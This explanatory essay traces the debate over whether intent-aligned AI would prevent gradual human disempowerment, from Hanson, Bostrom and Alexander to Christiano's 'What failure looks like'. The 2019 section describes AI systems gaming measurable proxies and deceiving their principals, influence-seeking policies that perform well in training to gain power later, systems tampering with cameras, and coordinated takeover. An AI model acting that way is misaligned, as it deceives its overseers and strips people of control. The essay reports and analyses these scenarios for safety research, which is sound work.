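# Would aligned AI prevent gradual disempowerment? How the debate developed, from the first multipolar scenarios to 2026

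## What intent alignment means and what it might leave unsolved

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Most writing on the dangers of advanced AI covers cases where this fails, and a system acquires its own aims and acts against the people who run it. Less has been written about whether people could still lose control of their economies, states and culture if every AI system tried to do what the person or organization it works for wanted. Researchers call the slow form of that loss gradual disempowerment, in which human influence shrinks step by step without AI systems ever banding together to seize power.

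Suppose a pension fund's managers tell their AI system to earn the best return the law allows, and it does so honestly and well. It moves savings into companies that run with very few employees, because those companies earn more, and it votes the fund's shares in favor of running companies that way. A ministry asks its own system to run public benefits more cheaply and to draft the rules for them, and errors and complaints fall. Some years later, the managers have learned that they lose money to rival funds when they overrule their system, and the ministry's officials no longer understand their own programs well enough to redesign them. Elections still take place, but a new government that promised to change course finds no official who can explain what a changed rule would do. Although both systems did what their users asked, the citizens have lost much of their say.

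Nobody has observed this whole sequence. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a similar one in which company boards go against their AI systems' advice and the share price falls, and officials cannot successfully change services they no longer understand. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are.

### Christiano's definition

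Whether the fund's system counts as aligned depends on what "aligned" means. Much of the later debate relies on a definition from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This property is now usually called intent alignment. H is what economists call a principal, the person or body on whose behalf someone else acts. For example, a homeowner is the principal of the estate agent who sells her house. In the case above, the fund's managers are the principal of one system and the ministry is the principal of the other.

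Christiano meant his definition to describe motives. He compares the AI system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. The assistant can misunderstand an instruction, or overlook a harmful side effect because he knows too little about the world or about H. He can even build an unaligned AI system while trying to build an aligned one. The assistant is still aligned with H in these cases, and teaching him more would make him better at his job without making him more aligned.

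In one of Christiano's examples, A buys apples for H because it believes H likes them, but H really prefers oranges. A is aligned on this definition because it is trying to do what H wants under that description (philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading), even though buying apples is not what H wants (the *de re* reading). An aligned system would also have to judge when to ask H, weighing how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be, and it can get that wrong too. So if the fund's system sincerely misjudges how its managers would feel about an economy with hardly any people in it, the result is bad even though the system is intent-aligned.

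Christiano deliberately chose a narrow definition. He thought a broader one was defensible, but he expected the additional problems it would cover to be much less urgent and to need quite different techniques. He had earlier used the term "control problem", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. That term also covers ways of coping with a system whose preferences differ from its operator's, such as locking it in a secure box. Alignment means preventing that difference.

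Christiano also called the definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what it means for a machine to try. We cannot simply infer a system's motives from its training objective, since evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness and few people make that their aim. He found "what H wants" even more problematic. This is a serious gap in the pension fund case, because a manager may want high returns this year and may also say, if asked, that she wants a country in which her children have some influence. Christiano's definition does not settle which of these wishes an aligned system serves when they conflict, and by 2021 the meaning of "aligned" was itself in dispute.

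*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" more broadly than Christiano does, to mean the degree to which an economy, a state or an AI system satisfies what people want. By that definition, an economy can be badly misaligned even when every AI system in it is aligned in Christiano's sense. Two people can therefore disagree about whether "alignment" would prevent disempowerment only because they define the word differently.

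### What the definition leaves out

The most obvious thing intent alignment leaves out is competence. In his 2019 talk *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano divided the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with the impacts of AI. The division matters here because an AI needs forecasting skill to warn its principal about a slow political change. A well-meaning system that was excellent at trading but poor at predicting what happens to institutions would give no useful warning.

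The definition also does not require the principal's wishes to be wise. Christiano separates getting an AI system to try to do the right thing from working out what the right thing is. An intent-aligned system may well point out consequences its principal has overlooked, if it thinks she would want to know. But if the managers hear about these consequences and still put returns above everything else, a system that does the same is intent-aligned with them.

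The definition contains one A and one H, so it does not address conflict between principals. Two intent-aligned systems whose principals want opposite things will work against each other, as opposing lawyers do in court. Everyday phrasing can hide this. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano first described intent alignment as your AI trying to do what "you" want, and a few sentences later as trying to do what "we" want. For a single user, the two mean the same thing. But a fund's managers, its members, a ministry and the voters do not share one set of wishes, unless some institution first turns their many wishes into one instruction.

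Intent alignment between one AI system and one principal is usually called single-single alignment. An example is a scheduling assistant that keeps a doctor's calendar the way she likes it. The label follows a scheme in Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which starts with one person delegating to one system and then adds more of each. Critch and Krueger expect that once one person can delegate a task to one system, others will copy the arrangement many times over.

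The label has to be stretched to fit the ministry, which is made up of many people and is supposed to act for a government, which in turn is supposed to act for citizens. Single-single alignment ensures only that the software does what the ministry wants. If the ministry has stopped listening to citizens, a perfectly faithful system will still carry out the ministry's wishes.

A world or a market is multipolar when many actors or AI systems compete and none dominates. For example, a pension market is multipolar if it has forty funds that lose clients whenever their returns lag, but not if a single state fund holds everybody's savings.

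The alignment tax is the extra cost, or the loss of performance, of using an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. If an aligned trading system earns 5 percent a year and an unaligned one earns 6, the tax is one percentage point. In the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere in between. Even a small tax could be hard for one of forty competing funds to bear, since it may lose clients to a fund that uses an unaligned system. Eliminating the tax would remove that pressure, but the forty funds would still be competing for the same clients.

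### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

"Losing control" can refer to quite different end states, and intent alignment bears on each of them differently.

| Outcome | Who makes the important decisions in the end | How it comes about | What intent alignment would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI | AI systems | Systems seek power against their principals' wishes, by deception or force | Prevent it, barring mistakes such as an aligned system that accidentally builds an unaligned one |
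| Power concentration | A few people | A small group seizes institutions, or economic change leaves it rich enough to bypass them | Little by itself, since the systems may be obeying those few people |
| Disempowerment of everyone | No human being | People and institutions hand over decisions bit by bit, each for its own reasons | Disputed |

The pension fund could be part of any of these. If its system secretly diverts money to buy computing power for itself, a takeover may have begun. If the fund's directors end up owning the automated companies and dictating policy to the minister, power has become concentrated, and the technology has worked very well for the directors. Everyone is disempowered only if the directors and the minister also lose the ability to change course when they want to. Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources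 or influence outcomes", and in this last case that must be true of even the most powerful people alive.

Gradual disempowerment is a process that could lead to more than one of these outcomes. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar points out that the same dynamics that might disempower all humans might instead disempower most of them and leave the rest with enormous power. Power concentration can also happen suddenly, for example if a small group seizes a government in a coup.

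Hadshar does not think these categories are cleanly separate, and expects many scenarios to mix human and AI power. In her post *New 80k problem profile*, she reports that some people see little point in distinguishing human takeover from AI takeover. They argue that most attempts would involve both people and AI systems, so observers could not tell the two apart at the time, and that most of the future's value would be lost either way. People also disagree about how small a group counts as "few". Some worry mainly about one ruler or a handful, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power.

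Those are fair reasons for not caring much about the distinction when ranking dangers, but they are weaker for judging what alignment would achieve. Two people who disagree about whether intent alignment solves the problem could both be right, because one may be thinking of AI takeover and the other of a few people who control obedient machines.

### Two opposing theses

According to the optimistic thesis, people with faithful and capable AI would see disempowerment coming and avoid it. They could ask where current trends lead and get a true answer, and they would act on it because hardly anyone wants to end up powerless. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, applies this reasoning to the leaders of the main states and AI companies. He argues that if they have solved alignment, truthful superintelligent assistants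 could tell them that their present course ends in catastrophe. He asks why they would then keep competing until they had lost control themselves.

The pessimistic thesis holds that competition and institutions can remove human influence even when each AI system serves its principal. The fund manager gets an accurate warning, but she knows that if she alone moves the savings elsewhere, her clients will leave for a rival and the automated companies will still find capital. The minister faces similar pressure from other countries. Each takes the best option available, and together they produce a result none of them wanted. Kulveit and colleagues similarly write that societal systems can drift away from human interests while every individual AI system follows its local goals as specified.

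That formulation is too weak to show that intent alignment is insufficient. A system can follow the specification "maximize returns" to the letter and produce a result that horrifies the managers who wrote it, but then it may not have been trying to do what they wanted. A stronger argument would need a case in which the principals received honest help with what they really wanted and still lost their influence.

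Davidson's argument also has a different limit, which is that it concerns people who already hold power. A truthful adviser may help a minister keep her position without helping her voters. Davidson accepts this. He regards extreme power concentration as a real risk and doubts only that everyone would lose power without misalignment. The two theses therefore contradict each other most directly over the third outcome in the table, in a world where AI systems are intent-aligned in Christiano's full sense. The disagreement is over whether people who foresee that outcome and do not want it can stop it.

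## Before 2019: competition among machines that obey their owners

Long before Christiano defined intent alignment, a few writers had worked out what might happen in a world full of capable machines that obey the law and work for whoever owns or hires them. They mostly asked who would earn a living in such a world and which kinds of minds would multiply. Later writers on gradual disempowerment adopted much of this earlier reasoning about wages, selection and competition.

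### Hanson's argument about wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) supposed that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run it as software before anyone can write human-level AI from scratch. He called the result an upload, and in later work an em, short for emulation. An upload would have all the skills of the original person, and a copy of it could start work at once.

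His example is an uploaded contract lawyer. A lender offers to fund the hardware for a copy of her, and the copy will repay the loan from its fees. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living on what remains. Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the fee, and she can keep agreeing until the fee reaches the lowest amount she would accept. A few willing lawyers can supply the whole market and drive down everyone's income, even if most lawyers find the idea repellent, provided there are too many willing ones to fix a price among themselves.

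Hanson announced a more general version in a mailing-list post in September 1998 and published it as *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). It covers any machine that can replace a worker, whether an upload or an AI. An employer will not pay a person more than it costs to rent a machine that does the job equally well. Competition among suppliers pushes that rent down to the cost of providing the machine, which is the interest on its purchase price plus the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. If computer prices halve every two years and interest rates stay constant, the wage ceiling also halves every two years. The ceiling can fall below what a person needs for food and housing, because a machine needs neither.

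This is consistent with two centuries of rising wages. In Hanson's model, every job makes the other jobs more valuable, so a computer that does one job cheaply raises the pay of people doing the rest. This effect dominates while machines are expensive and do few jobs, so wages rise. They fall only after machines have taken most jobs, and the change could come quickly. In one of his examples, people's productivity relative to computers is three times as high at a job three-quarters of the way up the scale of difficulty as at a job one-quarter of the way up. Machines could then go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years if computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year.

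Meanwhile total output grows much faster than before. For steady growth, Hanson's simplest model gives

growth rate = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the yearly improvement in general technology (1 percent), h is the growth of the human population (1.5 percent) and p is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 34.7 percent a year if they halve every two years). The Greek letters measure how strongly output responds to each input: 0.25 for labor (α), 0.5 for ordinary capital such as factories (β) and 0.02 for computers (γ). While people do the work, the formula gives (1 + 0.375 + 0.69) / 0.48, or 4.3 percent a year. Once machines can do the work, the economy can add labor as fast as it can build computers, so labor's 0.25 is added to the 0.02 for computers. Growth is then (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / 0.23, or 45 percent a year, and output doubles about every 18 months.

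The owners of capital receive that growth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine that can do a certain job rents for $40 an hour, and the rent halves every year. After six years it rents for about $0.63 an hour, so a person who works 2,000 hours a year can earn at most $1,250 from that job, down from $80,000. If she also started with $100,000 of capital that doubled every year, she would have $6.4 million by then, while a neighbor with the same job and no savings would be destitute.

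The argument holds even if every machine obeys its owner. When a correspondent asked Hanson why he had assumed that the machines were slaves, he replied (1998) that he had not, and that his results were the same either way. Investors recover their money from the earnings of machines they own, or from debts repaid by machines that own themselves. The argument does assume that machines can do the whole job and that their rent keeps falling. If chips or electricity became scarce enough to hold the rent at $40, the ceiling on the wage would also stay at $40.

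Wages could also keep rising if customers insisted on human service. When Hanson reserved a share of 0.05 for jobs only people could do, growth slowed to a doubling of output every 27 months, but human wages rose along with output. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that people might still be preferred as athletes, artists, lovers and leaders. He doubts that this would protect many workers, and compares them to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive before cars and tractors replaced them, and the number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. The economist Tyler Cowen is more hopeful in a passage included in *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter. He expects machines to keep complementing people, and the newly rich to hire others as therapists, coaches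 and personal servants.

### Rich but marginal

In 1994, Hanson advised readers to diversify out of their own labor and into assets such as mutual funds and real estate. He thought almost everyone could gain from uploads if people did this, or if governments taxed uploads and compensated those who would otherwise lose. But he told people who did not want to become heavily copied workers to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage", whose share of the world's wealth would keep shrinking.

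An ordinary person's share of the world's wealth would shrink because people spend money on living. Hanson expected the most successful families of uploads to give up every pleasure that did not pay for itself and reinvest the rest. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the world's capital doubles every year while a retired woman's grows by 90 percent, because she lives on part of the return. Her $100,000 becomes about $4.7 million after six years and about $38 billion after twenty, but by then her share of the total is only 36 percent of what it was at the start. If influence over firms and governments depends on relative wealth, she has lost most of hers, even though her standard of living is far higher.

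Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes such a world in detail. Its uploaded minds, called ems, crowd into a few dense cities and work for wages near subsistence, while ordinary humans live elsewhere, retired on their investments. Humans who reach that time without assets, insurance or charity are in serious trouble. In a talk on the book, Hanson explained that he expected uploads first because veteran AI researchers had told him their field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years, which implied another two to four centuries. But the wage argument applies to any machine that can do the job. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), granted the technology but complained that the book's reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". Hanson did not present the book as a precise forecast, and in an interview Andy Fitch cited his odds of complete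 accuracy as less than one in a thousand.

Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence* describes a rich outcome and a poor one, which differ mainly in population. He assumes cheap substitutes for human workers, light regulation and strong property rights, so that capital earns all the income. People who own capital become very wealthy, and those who own none could still become rich through gifts, taxes or state schemes. However, if every new person or digital mind can claim a share of a common pool, the population will grow until each share barely supports life. Most humans might then be "idle rentiers" living on tiny savings, surrounded by medicine and technology they cannot afford. Requiring parents to provide for their own offspring or copies would avoid this.

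### Bostrom's argument about selection

Bostrom's earlier paper *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) is about which kinds of minds would survive in such an economy. He argued against the belief that evolution tends to produce more of what people value. Humans enjoy music, play and friendship partly because these once helped their ancestors survive or attract mates. In a new environment, the same traits may only use up resources. Agents without them would then save more, copy themselves more and gradually make up most of the population.

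He described two ways this could go. In one, future minds work all the time and have no fun, because minds that take time off for hobbies are outcompeted. In the other, uploads buy standard software modules to do more and more of their thinking. Each purchase makes an upload better at its job, but eventually no conscious person may be left. He repeated the worry in *Superintelligence*, imagining a society of economic and technical marvels in which nobody is conscious, "a Disneyland with no children."

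Selection of this kind requires only variation among agents, inheritance of their traits, and rewards for efficiency, so it can happen without crime or rebellion. Copying makes it fast, because a successful upload can have thousands of identical successors within days, whereas human parents take decades to raise a few children who differ from them. Bostrom's case is weaker about how large the handicap would be. A mind that spends one percent of its income on music declines much more slowly than one that spends half, and some of what people value, such as curiosity or cooperation, may not be a handicap at all.

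Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a single authority that makes the world's highest-level decisions. It could tax the ruthlessly efficient agents or subsidize those with the traits people care about. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code strong enough to maintain itself. One country could not do this alone, because rivals that allowed the efficient agents could outgrow it. Bostrom thought the singleton would have to be in place before those agents held much of the power. A singleton would end the competition, but it would concentrate extreme power in the hands of whoever ran it.

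### The multipolar trap

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, generalized the problem in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay named after a god who demanded child sacrifice. He described competitors who are all trying to get more of one thing, such as profit. One of them discovers that it can get slightly more by giving up something else they all value. The others must do the same or go under. Once all the survivors have done so, none has an advantage and all are worse off than before. Alexander called this a multipolar trap, and it is the mechanism behind a race to the bottom.

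In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake and each earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, which wipes out all the profit. If all the farms install a filter that costs $300 a month, they earn $700 each. An owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. If every owner does this, profits fall back to zero. An owner with a conscience can keep his filter on for a while, but once more than 700 farms are polluting, those still running filters make a loss.

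Every owner on the lake would prefer that everyone use a filter. An honest AI adviser could tell one owner exactly where the lake was heading, but it would also have to tell him that he would earn more by switching off his own filter. It could help him only by finding a way to bind the other 999 to keep theirs on. Alexander's essay therefore provides a case the pessimistic thesis needs, in which people understand the outcome, dislike it and produce it anyway.

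Alexander also asked why the world is not already as bad as this suggests, and gave four reasons. People often have spare resources, which let them be inefficient. Bodies have limits, so even a ruthless employer has to let workers sleep. Firms compete partly by giving customers what they want, and people can coordinate through laws, agreements and customs. He expected technology to weaken most of these protections, for example because machines do not need sleep, and he trusted only coordination in the long run. His solution was a superintelligent "Gardener", similar to Bostrom's singleton, with human values and enough power to stop the competition.

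Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that this is too pessimistic, because Alexander seems to assume complete selfishness, and people who are only 95 percent selfish would escape many traps. But that much concern for others isn't enough in the fish farm example. An owner who pollutes costs the other 999 farms a total of $999. If he counts each dollar of their loss as five cents of his own, the harm to them feels like a loss of about $50, and he still comes out well ahead. He would have to count each dollar as about 30 cents before he kept his filter on. Small amounts of goodwill can still matter a great deal when people deal with each other repeatedly, or when they only have to vote for a rule and not bear the cost alone.

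Two years later Alexander applied the idea to automated companies, in his *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em*. He imagined a battery maker that replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with software, because each change raises profits. An investment algorithm then buys the company's shares, and its batteries go into trucks that carry materials between other automated firms. Growth continues, but it no longer benefits any person. Critch's production web of 2020 and 2021 has much the same structure.

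### Whether property rights would hold

The authors assumed different things about control and law, and their endings differ accordingly.

| Work | Who controls the machines | Property and law | Where people end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 1994 | Uploads control themselves and repay their loans | Secure if uploads are part of society | Owners rich but marginal, others dependent on aid |
| Hanson, 2001 | Owners, or the machines themselves | Secure by assumption | Wages perhaps below subsistence, but capital owners richer |
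| *The Age of Em* | Ems work for pay under strong competitive pressure | Mostly secure | Retired and comfortable if they have assets |
| Bostrom, 2004 | Each agent acts for itself | Do not prevent selection | Beings with the traits people value may die out |
| *Superintelligence*, on multipolar worlds | Owners or employers, for the most part | Strong property rights, light regulation | Rich, poor or starving, depending on capital and population |
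| Alexander, 2014 | Makes little difference to the trap | Useful only if they bind every competitor | Human values competed away, perhaps humans too |

Everyone in the table who ends up comfortable does so by owning property, so it matters whether uploads or machines would respect human property. Hanson thought they probably would. In 1994 he asked why young people do not refuse to pay for their parents' Social Security, and why short people do not kill all the tall people tonight. He answered that a group that starts a massacre cannot be sure who will be next, and that short people have tall friends. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighboring nations, or slaves and their masters. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among humans and use the same banks and courts, and he warned against treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily. In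 *The Age of Em* he added that uploads would rely on these shared institutions to keep the peace among themselves, which would give them a reason not to undermine the institutions by robbing humans.

Hanson's own forecast weakens the part about friends. People who have stopped working no longer have uploads as colleagues. One of the uploads he describes is 7 millimeters tall and thinks about 260 times faster than a human, so a one-minute chat with a person would feel to it like more than four hours.

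War is a separate danger that obedient machines do not remove. In a 1998 exchange with Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his warnings about AI, quoted an argument by Gubrud that fully automated arms production would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable, because each side would feel pressure to strike first. Revolutions have also wiped out valid claims, including those of Russian bondholders after 1917. An investor who expects to live on capital for centuries needs the law to survive a much larger upheaval than those revolutions.

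*Superintelligence 18*, the guide to the next part of Bostrom's chapter, judges these risks to be fairly small and says humans would do quite well if they had some investments, limited their population and did not lose too much to theft or clever maneuvering. A commenter there replied that less efficient groups would have to defend their wealth indefinitely against more efficient ones, which could use force, hacking, persuasion or politics, and doubted that anyone knew how to arrange this. Another participant had assumed an authority strong enough to enforce the law on everybody. The commenter answered that such an authority would be a singleton, so Hanson's comfortable retirees may depend on the singleton Bostrom proposed. In 2024 and 2025 other writers also questioned whether states would go on protecting people whose work they no longer needed.

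## 2019: Christiano's account of a slow loss of control

Hanson, Bostrom and Alexander had mostly imagined machines that do their jobs faithfully. In March 2019, Christiano's post *What failure looks like* described a slow loss of human influence in which the machines are less faithful. It gives two scenarios that he thought more realistic than the usual picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. In Part I, society comes to run on AI systems that pursue measurable substitutes for what people want. In Part II, some systems seek influence for themselves and eventually stop cooperating. Christiano called these the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", a condition that readers have often overlooked.

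### Part I: goals that are easy to measure

Christiano's first example is persuading Bob to vote for Alice. A campaigner can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. The helper has to understand why the advice would be good for Bob. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase people's wealth on paper than their actual control over resources.

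Organizations already tend to favor goals that are easy to measure over goals that are not. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap, because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for the ones that score well, and this works best when the goal can be measured. He thought human reasoning about the future would gradually lose out to reasoning developed through this kind of search.

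People would try to harness the technology by choosing proxies, measurable quantities that normally go along with what they care about. Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce complaints and make residents report feeling safer. At first the system may do this by catching more burglars. Eventually it does better by hiding the force's failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens. Companies that pursue profit end up manipulating customers, capturing regulators, and resorting to extortion and theft. Laws designed to look effective end up weakening people's ability to notice problems. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

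People would notice some of this and respond. A city might add an independent survey of crime victims, or forbid the police to discourage complaints. Christiano expected such repairs to work for a while. But as the systems became more complex, people would no longer be able to design the next repair by reasoning, and would have to use trial and error for that too. The process that designed the repairs would then pursue its own measurable target. Eventually, millions of systems would oppose large reforms because the reforms threatened their scores.

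In his 2021 interview with Filan, the host of AXRP, Christiano explained why successful repairs could be misleading. He compared an AI system to an employee who cares only about this week's performance review and fakes some numbers. An employer who discovers this a week later can start judging performance over a month, and that kind of cheating stops working. A longer evaluation period fixes every failure anyone has seen so far. The remaining failures are more elaborate or take longer to show up than any before them. The last one is irreversible, because the systems either deceive people permanently or take control of the reviews.

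There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really do get richer for a while, and intellectuals disagree about whether the AI systems' aims are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Many others sense that something is wrong, but their reforms are badly directed. A state that sharply slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. In the interview, Christiano compared humanity to a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates never have any effect, and who can't find out who is responsible.

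### Part II: systems that seek influence

Part II is about what training might produce by accident. Training tries out many policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that perform well. In a comment under the post, Christiano gave the example of a policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. It works out that performing well in training will help it get them later, so it performs well and training keeps it. It may score the same as a policy that wants to do its job.

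Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. They might be common, because influence is useful for a wide variety of goals, while only a narrow range of goals would match the intended one. But training changes policies gradually, so it might produce one with roughly the right goal before any policy was sophisticated enough to perform well just to gain influence later. He thought it very plausible that influence seekers would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

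Influence-seeking AI systems would be difficult to remove. If developers give more influence to systems that seem honest, influence seekers have a reason to seem honest. Catching them requires understanding something they don't, so once AI systems outthink people, the job must go to other AI systems, which may also seek influence.

Early on, influence seekers would mostly make themselves useful. An automated company might occasionally run off with its investors' money, but if people dealt well with small failures like this, they might never see a medium-sized one that alarmed them enough to act. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster could cause several systems to fail at once. The disruption would push other systems into unfamiliar conditions, and the influence seekers would stop cooperating because they now had more to gain from controlling what came afterwards. People could also lose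 control quietly, with military leaders giving an order and finding that nobody carries it out.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would police each other. He argued that society might not recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but that this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, replied that strong coordination may not be necessary, since many military commanders broke away during China's warlord era without much of it. Ngo later reread the scenario and lowered his confidence in it because he found it too vague. For example, he couldn't tell whether AI systems would need to control armies before the failure became irreversible.

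### Both parts assume that alignment has failed

In Part I, AI systems deceive the people they work for. An intent-aligned adviser would tell the investor that her money had achieved nothing. The police chief wants less crime, but his system is trying to produce fewer complaints. Both systems fail Christiano's 2018 definition of intent alignment. By contrast, the managers of the pension fund described earlier lose control even though their system gives them honest answers.

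His example of companies is less clear-cut. If shareholders want profit and don't care how they get it, a system that captures regulators on their behalf is aligned with them, and the public still suffers. Christiano didn't separate this case from the others, and later writers who argue that alignment is not enough rely on similar cases.

Christiano confirmed in the comments that he was only describing what happens if intent alignment remains unsolved. Dai had first taken "failure" to mean any failure to prevent harm from AI, and listed other dangers, such as AI-powered propaganda that makes everyone effectively insane and groups of people using AI to build their own utopias, some of them terrible. Christiano classed both as problems separate from intent alignment. His median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

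Tobias Baumann asked why a generally intelligent system should be limited to goals that are easy to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not be limited in this way, but said he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with current methods. He added that overcoming the problem would in some real sense require "solving alignment". Another commenter quoted a later remark in which Christiano counted the catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of misaligned power-seeking.

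"Gradual Disempowerment", the 2025 paper that later critics compared with Part I, similarly describes rising wealth and institutions that nobody can steer. But its thesis is that people could lose control even if each AI system did as it was told, and Christiano's post does not argue for this. Later in 2019, he asked whether people with aligned AI could keep their share of influence.

### The role of force

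Dylan Matthews, summarizing the post for Vox, wrote that Part I "envisions human irrelevance" and not exactly extinction. He also took "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, blamed Christiano's wording for such misreadings. He argued that by the end of the story any effective army would be robotic, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would command force that people could not overcome.

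Christiano largely agreed. He had used "influence" to mean power in general, with control of the military as a central example, and he accepted that robot armies were an important part of Part II. He defended their absence from the early stages of Part I by arguing that developers could probably train systems to avoid actions whose predicted results would look unacceptable on video. He thought the videos could still look fine after society had gone off course. Shulman pointed out that Christiano himself had warned that an AI system might tamper with the cameras. Christiano thought people would probably prevent such blatant failures for a long time, even if they failed at the deeper problem.

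He also conceded that Part I was "misleading" about timing. It described the period when people could still have acted, but a robot takeover might follow about a year later, and few people would then care about the slow part. Shulman doubted that the slow part would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align the next systems better and undo the manipulation, while people who had lost the ability to do that would go on to lose nearly everything.

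### Would the losses really be so large?

Economists have long studied what happens when a principal hires an agent whose work she cannot fully observe. Suppose a roofer would repair a homeowner's roof for $10,000 but gets $11,000 because only he knows how easy the job is. The extra $1,000 is an agency rent. The homeowner also suffers an agency failure if the roofer uses cheap nails where she can't see them.

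In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson objected that Christiano's story did not fit this research. If AI helps people do twice as much, he argued, we would expect them to lose about twice as much to their agents, which still leaves them better off. Christiano's story seemed to require losses that grow until people are catastrophically worse off. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find modest losses, and they have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Hanson doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help running a kingdom would be worse off with more capable advisers, and he said that anyone who thought AI was radically different had to make the case for it.

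Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson followed this up in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents, and he said it did not. Ordinary rents would make AI systems richer, and people would probably be richer too, just as China's rise makes Americans better off in absolute terms. The danger would come from conflict, or from people's shrinking share of influence over the future. If human wealth rose from 100 to 400 while AI systems went from nothing to 600, people would be four times as rich but own only 40 percent of the total.

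On this reading, the worst losses happen outside the relationship that economists model. Carlier and Davidson gave the example of an agent who uses her pay to buy a gun and later shoots her employer. She may have paid for the gun out of her rents, but no theory of rents measures the harm. They also thought Hanson's reading of the original post was reasonable, because Christiano had written as if people's lives would get worse even without conflict. They cited the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who objected to that stronger claim on the grounds that life has kept improving since the industrial revolution, even though societies have pursued more proxies and pursued them harder.

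The existing models give some indication of how large the rents might be. Rents tend to rise when tasks are complex and hard to monitor, and fall when agents compete. Since AI systems are easy to copy, competition among them might be intense. The models are much less informative about an agent far smarter than its principal. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. They consulted contract theorists but did not describe the search in enough detail for others to repeat it. In most models, the principal also knows every action open to the agent, which rules out a disastrous surprise from the start. Daniel Garrett, one of the economists they consulted, explained that such a surprise is easy to model, and that economists may neglect it because the result is so obvious.

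Stuart Armstrong also objected that the models assume courts can enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson replied that people would stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce agreements with them. That seems too confident, since a firm might accept some cheating if the systems were still profitable. The case of Edward V shows how much Hanson's example depends on institutions that restrain the adviser. Edward was twelve when he became king of England in 1483, and within three months his protector had taken the throne as Richard III. One such case doesn't refute Hanson's claim about what happens on average.

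Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature provides little evidence for or against Christiano's scenario, but that new models of rents could be useful. Others have since taken up the approach. A comment under Hanson's post reports that Phelps and Ranson (2023) found shopping agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overriding their principals' objectives. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the theory to AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals. This work also concerns agents whose aims differ from their principals', so it cannot show what would happen if the aims matched.

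### Why people might not be able to recover

In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), Sam Clarke identified five obstacles to reversing the outcome of Part I. Anyone who stops using the AI systems falls behind competitors, and people who profit from the systems lobby against change. It may be unclear whether anything is wrong. Society may come to depend on the systems and stop training people to replace them. The systems themselves may also resist.

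His closest historical comparison was the colonization of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and tools. Tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, so each tribe had a strong reason to trade. In 1848 the British bought over 30 percent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. The case shows how trades that help each seller can leave all of them weaker, although the Māori lost influence to other people rather than to their own agents.

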